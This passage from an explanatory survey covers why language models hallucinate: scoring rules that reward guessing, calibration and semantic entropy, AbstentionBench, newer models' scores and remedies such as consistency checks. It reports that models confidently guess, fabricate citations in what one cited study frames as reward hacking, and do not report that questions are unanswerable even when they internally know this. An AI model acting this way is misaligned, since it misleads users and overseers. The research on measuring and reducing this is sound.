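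p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

Suppose that someone is about to close a valve on an unfamiliar machine. The pressure could rise, fall, stay the same or start to oscillate, and the model has no reason to prefer any of these. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A guess is right a quarter of the time, so it scores on average

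0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2

and the model should decline. If a manual raises its chance of being right to 80%, an answer scores 0.2 on average and is worth giving.

With no penalty for errors, the same blind guess scores an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, while declining scores zero. On 100 such questions, a model that guesses will get about 25 right and rank above one that declines them all, even though it also makes about 75 false statements. Without a penalty, the average score equals p, the chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever p is above zero.

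*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

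### Objections to the incentive argument

The argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but not that this is why models guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for evidence of that causal link. The study's 900 questions ask for court cases or scientific papers. Some concern well-known works, others concern real but obscure ones, and the rest have no correct citation. Naboulsi compared twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the versions that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in those trained further. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the further-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

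If models fabricate citations because training rewards it, fabrication should increase most on the questions where the incentive is strongest. Naboulsi registered this prediction in advance, and it failed. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite something. Naboulsi therefore calls the incentive explanation possible but unproven, and notes that proving it would require intervening in training by changing the reward.

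According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and developers use such ratings in training. Test scores may therefore not be the main incentive for models to answer confidently. If ratings matter as much as tests, changing the tests won't be enough to prevent confident answers that lack support.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, only continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it doesn't know. When no learned pattern fits, they say, it must produce something plausible, however it is rewarded. A transformer must always output something, but that output can be "I don't know." They reply that declining is one more learned pattern, with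 no connection to what the model knows.

The SimpleQA results contradict that reply. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost all of the questions it had previously declined. Its share of right answers rose by 6 points and its share of errors by 56. About nine in ten of these new answers were wrong, so its refusals did track which questions it could answer correctly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally encode whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to report when it has none.

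*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. Both claims can be true, because the proof rules out a model that is always right, but a program that answers ten memorised questions and declines all others never says anything false.

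### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and 60 of them are correct. The model is overconfident, with a gap of 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy. If it makes another 100 predictions with 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap is zero. Researchers call the average gap over all 200 predictions, which is 15 points here, the expected calibration error.

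A model can have a low calibration error and still give false or useless answers. A model that picked one of the four effects of the valve at random and always stated 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence in every answer.

There are three common ways to find out how confident a model is:

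- Token probability is the probability that the network gives to the words of its answer, often just the first token. It can be misleadingly low when there are many ways to say the same thing. A model that is sure the pressure will rise may divide its probability among "It rises", "It goes up" and "The pressure increases".
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It was fairly accurate for the economics forecasts described earlier, but it is often unreliable.
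- Agreement across repeated answers shows whether the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question several times.

Semantic entropy measures agreement in meaning. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, a program collects several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. In the version in *HalluScan* (2026), two answers belong together if each implies the other, and the share of answers in group k is pₖ. The entropy is then

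H = −Σ pₖ × log pₖ

These are the results, with natural logarithms, for eight answers to the question of what closing the valve will do:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 8 "rises", in various wordings | 0 |
| 6 "rises", 1 "falls", 1 "stays the same" | 0.74 |
| 2 for each of the four effects | 1.39 |

The last row is what we would expect from a model without the relevant knowledge. Each of its eight answers might still be stated confidently, so a user who saw only one would have no warning. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) attributes overconfident hallucinations to this mismatch between how certain an answer sounds and how much repeated answers vary.

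Low semantic entropy is weaker evidence that a model knows the answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake. For example, a model that confuses observing a lit lamp with lighting it might answer 74% every time someone asks what happens after do(lamp = lit). That answer would be wrong even though its semantic entropy would be zero.

### Certain, wrong and better informed

Some confident errors don't come from missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took factual questions that a model consistently answered correctly, asked them again in a slightly different setting, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In one setting, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a test.

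The team classed answers as certain or uncertain using the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain, depending on the model and on whether the team measured certainty by token probability, the probability gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. In the child setting, about 20% of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from the version also trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9. The additional training seems to have made the model's errors look more certain. OpenAI found something similar in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

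The errors weren't just noise. For a Llama model, the certain errors in one setting overlapped with those in the other by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. (The overlap is the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either.)

The Alice and Bob setting is a questionable test because its prompt states that guessing is better than not answering and that most students get at most three out of four questions right, so the model may have been playing a mediocre student. The child setting has no such hint and gave similar results, so the main finding probably stands. But all the models date from 2024 and are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

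*HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. The first distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because supplying a fact helps a model that lacks it but not one that already has it and still answers incorrectly.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some contain a false premise, and some depend on personal opinion or recent events. Others are underspecified because the situation or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

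The main score is the share of such questions on which the model abstained, either by admitting uncertainty or by pointing out the flaw in the question. The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

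Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. The team tested two reasoning models and found that their abstention was on average 24% lower than that of the ordinary models they were built from. It also fell in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason at greater length usually raised accuracy, but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning even when they didn't in their final answer.

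Snapshots from the training of one open model, Tülu 3, suggest a reason. The first stages of further training mostly improved abstention, except when the context was underspecified. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, reduced it again. This is perhaps the best evidence for the incentive argument, because it compares the same model before and after training that rewards only correct results. But the last stage also changed the training data, so the reward may not be the only cause.

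A small language model did the grading and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### What newer models do

Newer models make fewer false statements of fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of difficult knowledge questions called AA-Omniscience. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the top score later rose to 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

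In the newest version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy, 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so when these two models can't answer correctly, they nearly always decline. A low rate alone is not impressive, because a model can get one by declining almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that Artificial Analysis tested without reasoning, presumably did this on the earlier version, where it had the lowest rate, 1%.

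Fake citations have also become rare in the newest models, according to a Stanford study that Gubailovsky describes in *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*. Nearly half of the weaknesses the study examined had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Naboulsi's 56.7% comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the leading commercial ones.

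These results are about factual questions, and causal questions may be harder to decline. A model can decline to give a stranger's birthday because it has no memory of one. To decline the question about the lamp switch, it has to infer that several different machines could have produced the same log, even though the log looks complete.

*CausalDS* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when data can't determine an effect. It gives them a story and a table of data, both generated from an invented causal system. It also describes CauGym, which generates probability questions from random causal graphs. When a question lacks necessary information, the only answer CauGym accepts is "LACK_CONDITION".

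A model's caution may also depend on how someone asks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that context can make models less likely to refrain from causal claims when they have only statistics. A manager who asks which discount to offer may therefore get a confident causal claim where a statistics student would get a warning. Wording can also make a model too cautious, as a warning about correlation did in one of the earlier tests of causal discovery.

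### Forms of confident error

Wrong answers about unfamiliar systems take a few recurring forms:

- A borrowed mechanism comes from a similar, better-known system. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for, one candidate answer was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, whose abbreviation is PG&E, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, record. The earlier comparison of the gene TXNIP with genes for energy production was the same kind of error.
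- An invented link connects things that have no connection, or connects a real thing to one that doesn't exist. For PGGB, Claude also suggested a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist. A fabricated citation is an invented link between a claim and a source.
- False precision gives an exact value where the evidence supports only a rough one. DeepSeek's three birthdays are an example. A model that knew only the season should have said "sometime in autumn".
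- A missing "it depends" hides a condition that changes the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The dose is 50 mg for a dog of 10 kg and 150 mg for one of 30 kg, so any single number is a guess.

Borrowing a mechanism from a familiar system is a sensible way to form a hypothesis about a new one, but it becomes an error when the model ignores evidence that the new system is different. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes research in which models relied on whether a statement appeared in their training data instead of on the premise they were given. A model that did this with a new machine would favour the familiar mechanism even when the machine's description rules it out.

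These forms can also occur together. An agent that stops experimenting early may assume a familiar linear law and then state its coefficients to the last digit. The false conclusions that agents drew in unfamiliar games were also specific.

### Remedies and what they cost

The clearest measurements come from a check by Kalai and colleagues. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it declines to answer. The table shows percentages of questions without and with the check. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

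| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

For Gemini, the check removed 19 points of errors and 10 points of right answers. That is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The trade-off was better for GPT-5, which lost 30 points of errors and 7 of right answers. But the check lowered every model's plain accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

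The check can't catch an error that the model makes both times, which probably explains most of the errors that remained. Semantic entropy has the same weakness. The check also takes three requests instead of one.

Telling the model how errors are penalized also helps, and needs no extra requests. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the scoring rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised these scores to 0.30 and 0.26. Without the check, all four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they still had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question.

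Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a system prompt (a standing instruction) describing the situations in which they shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models got better at abstaining, with no significant rise in needless refusals. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, since the prompt lists the situations for the model.

Ackermann and Emanuilov instead put a separate program between the model and the user. It checks each claim against a database of facts and blocks any claim the database doesn't support. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. But no such database exists for an unseen system, so a strict program would have to block every prediction about it.

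Training could in principle teach a model to adjust its caution to the user's needs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method in which the user states the required confidence and the model answers or abstains accordingly. An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved much the same whatever confidence was required. A model that did adjust its caution would be useful for the valve question, where 25% confidence may be enough to choose the first experiment but not to run a factory.
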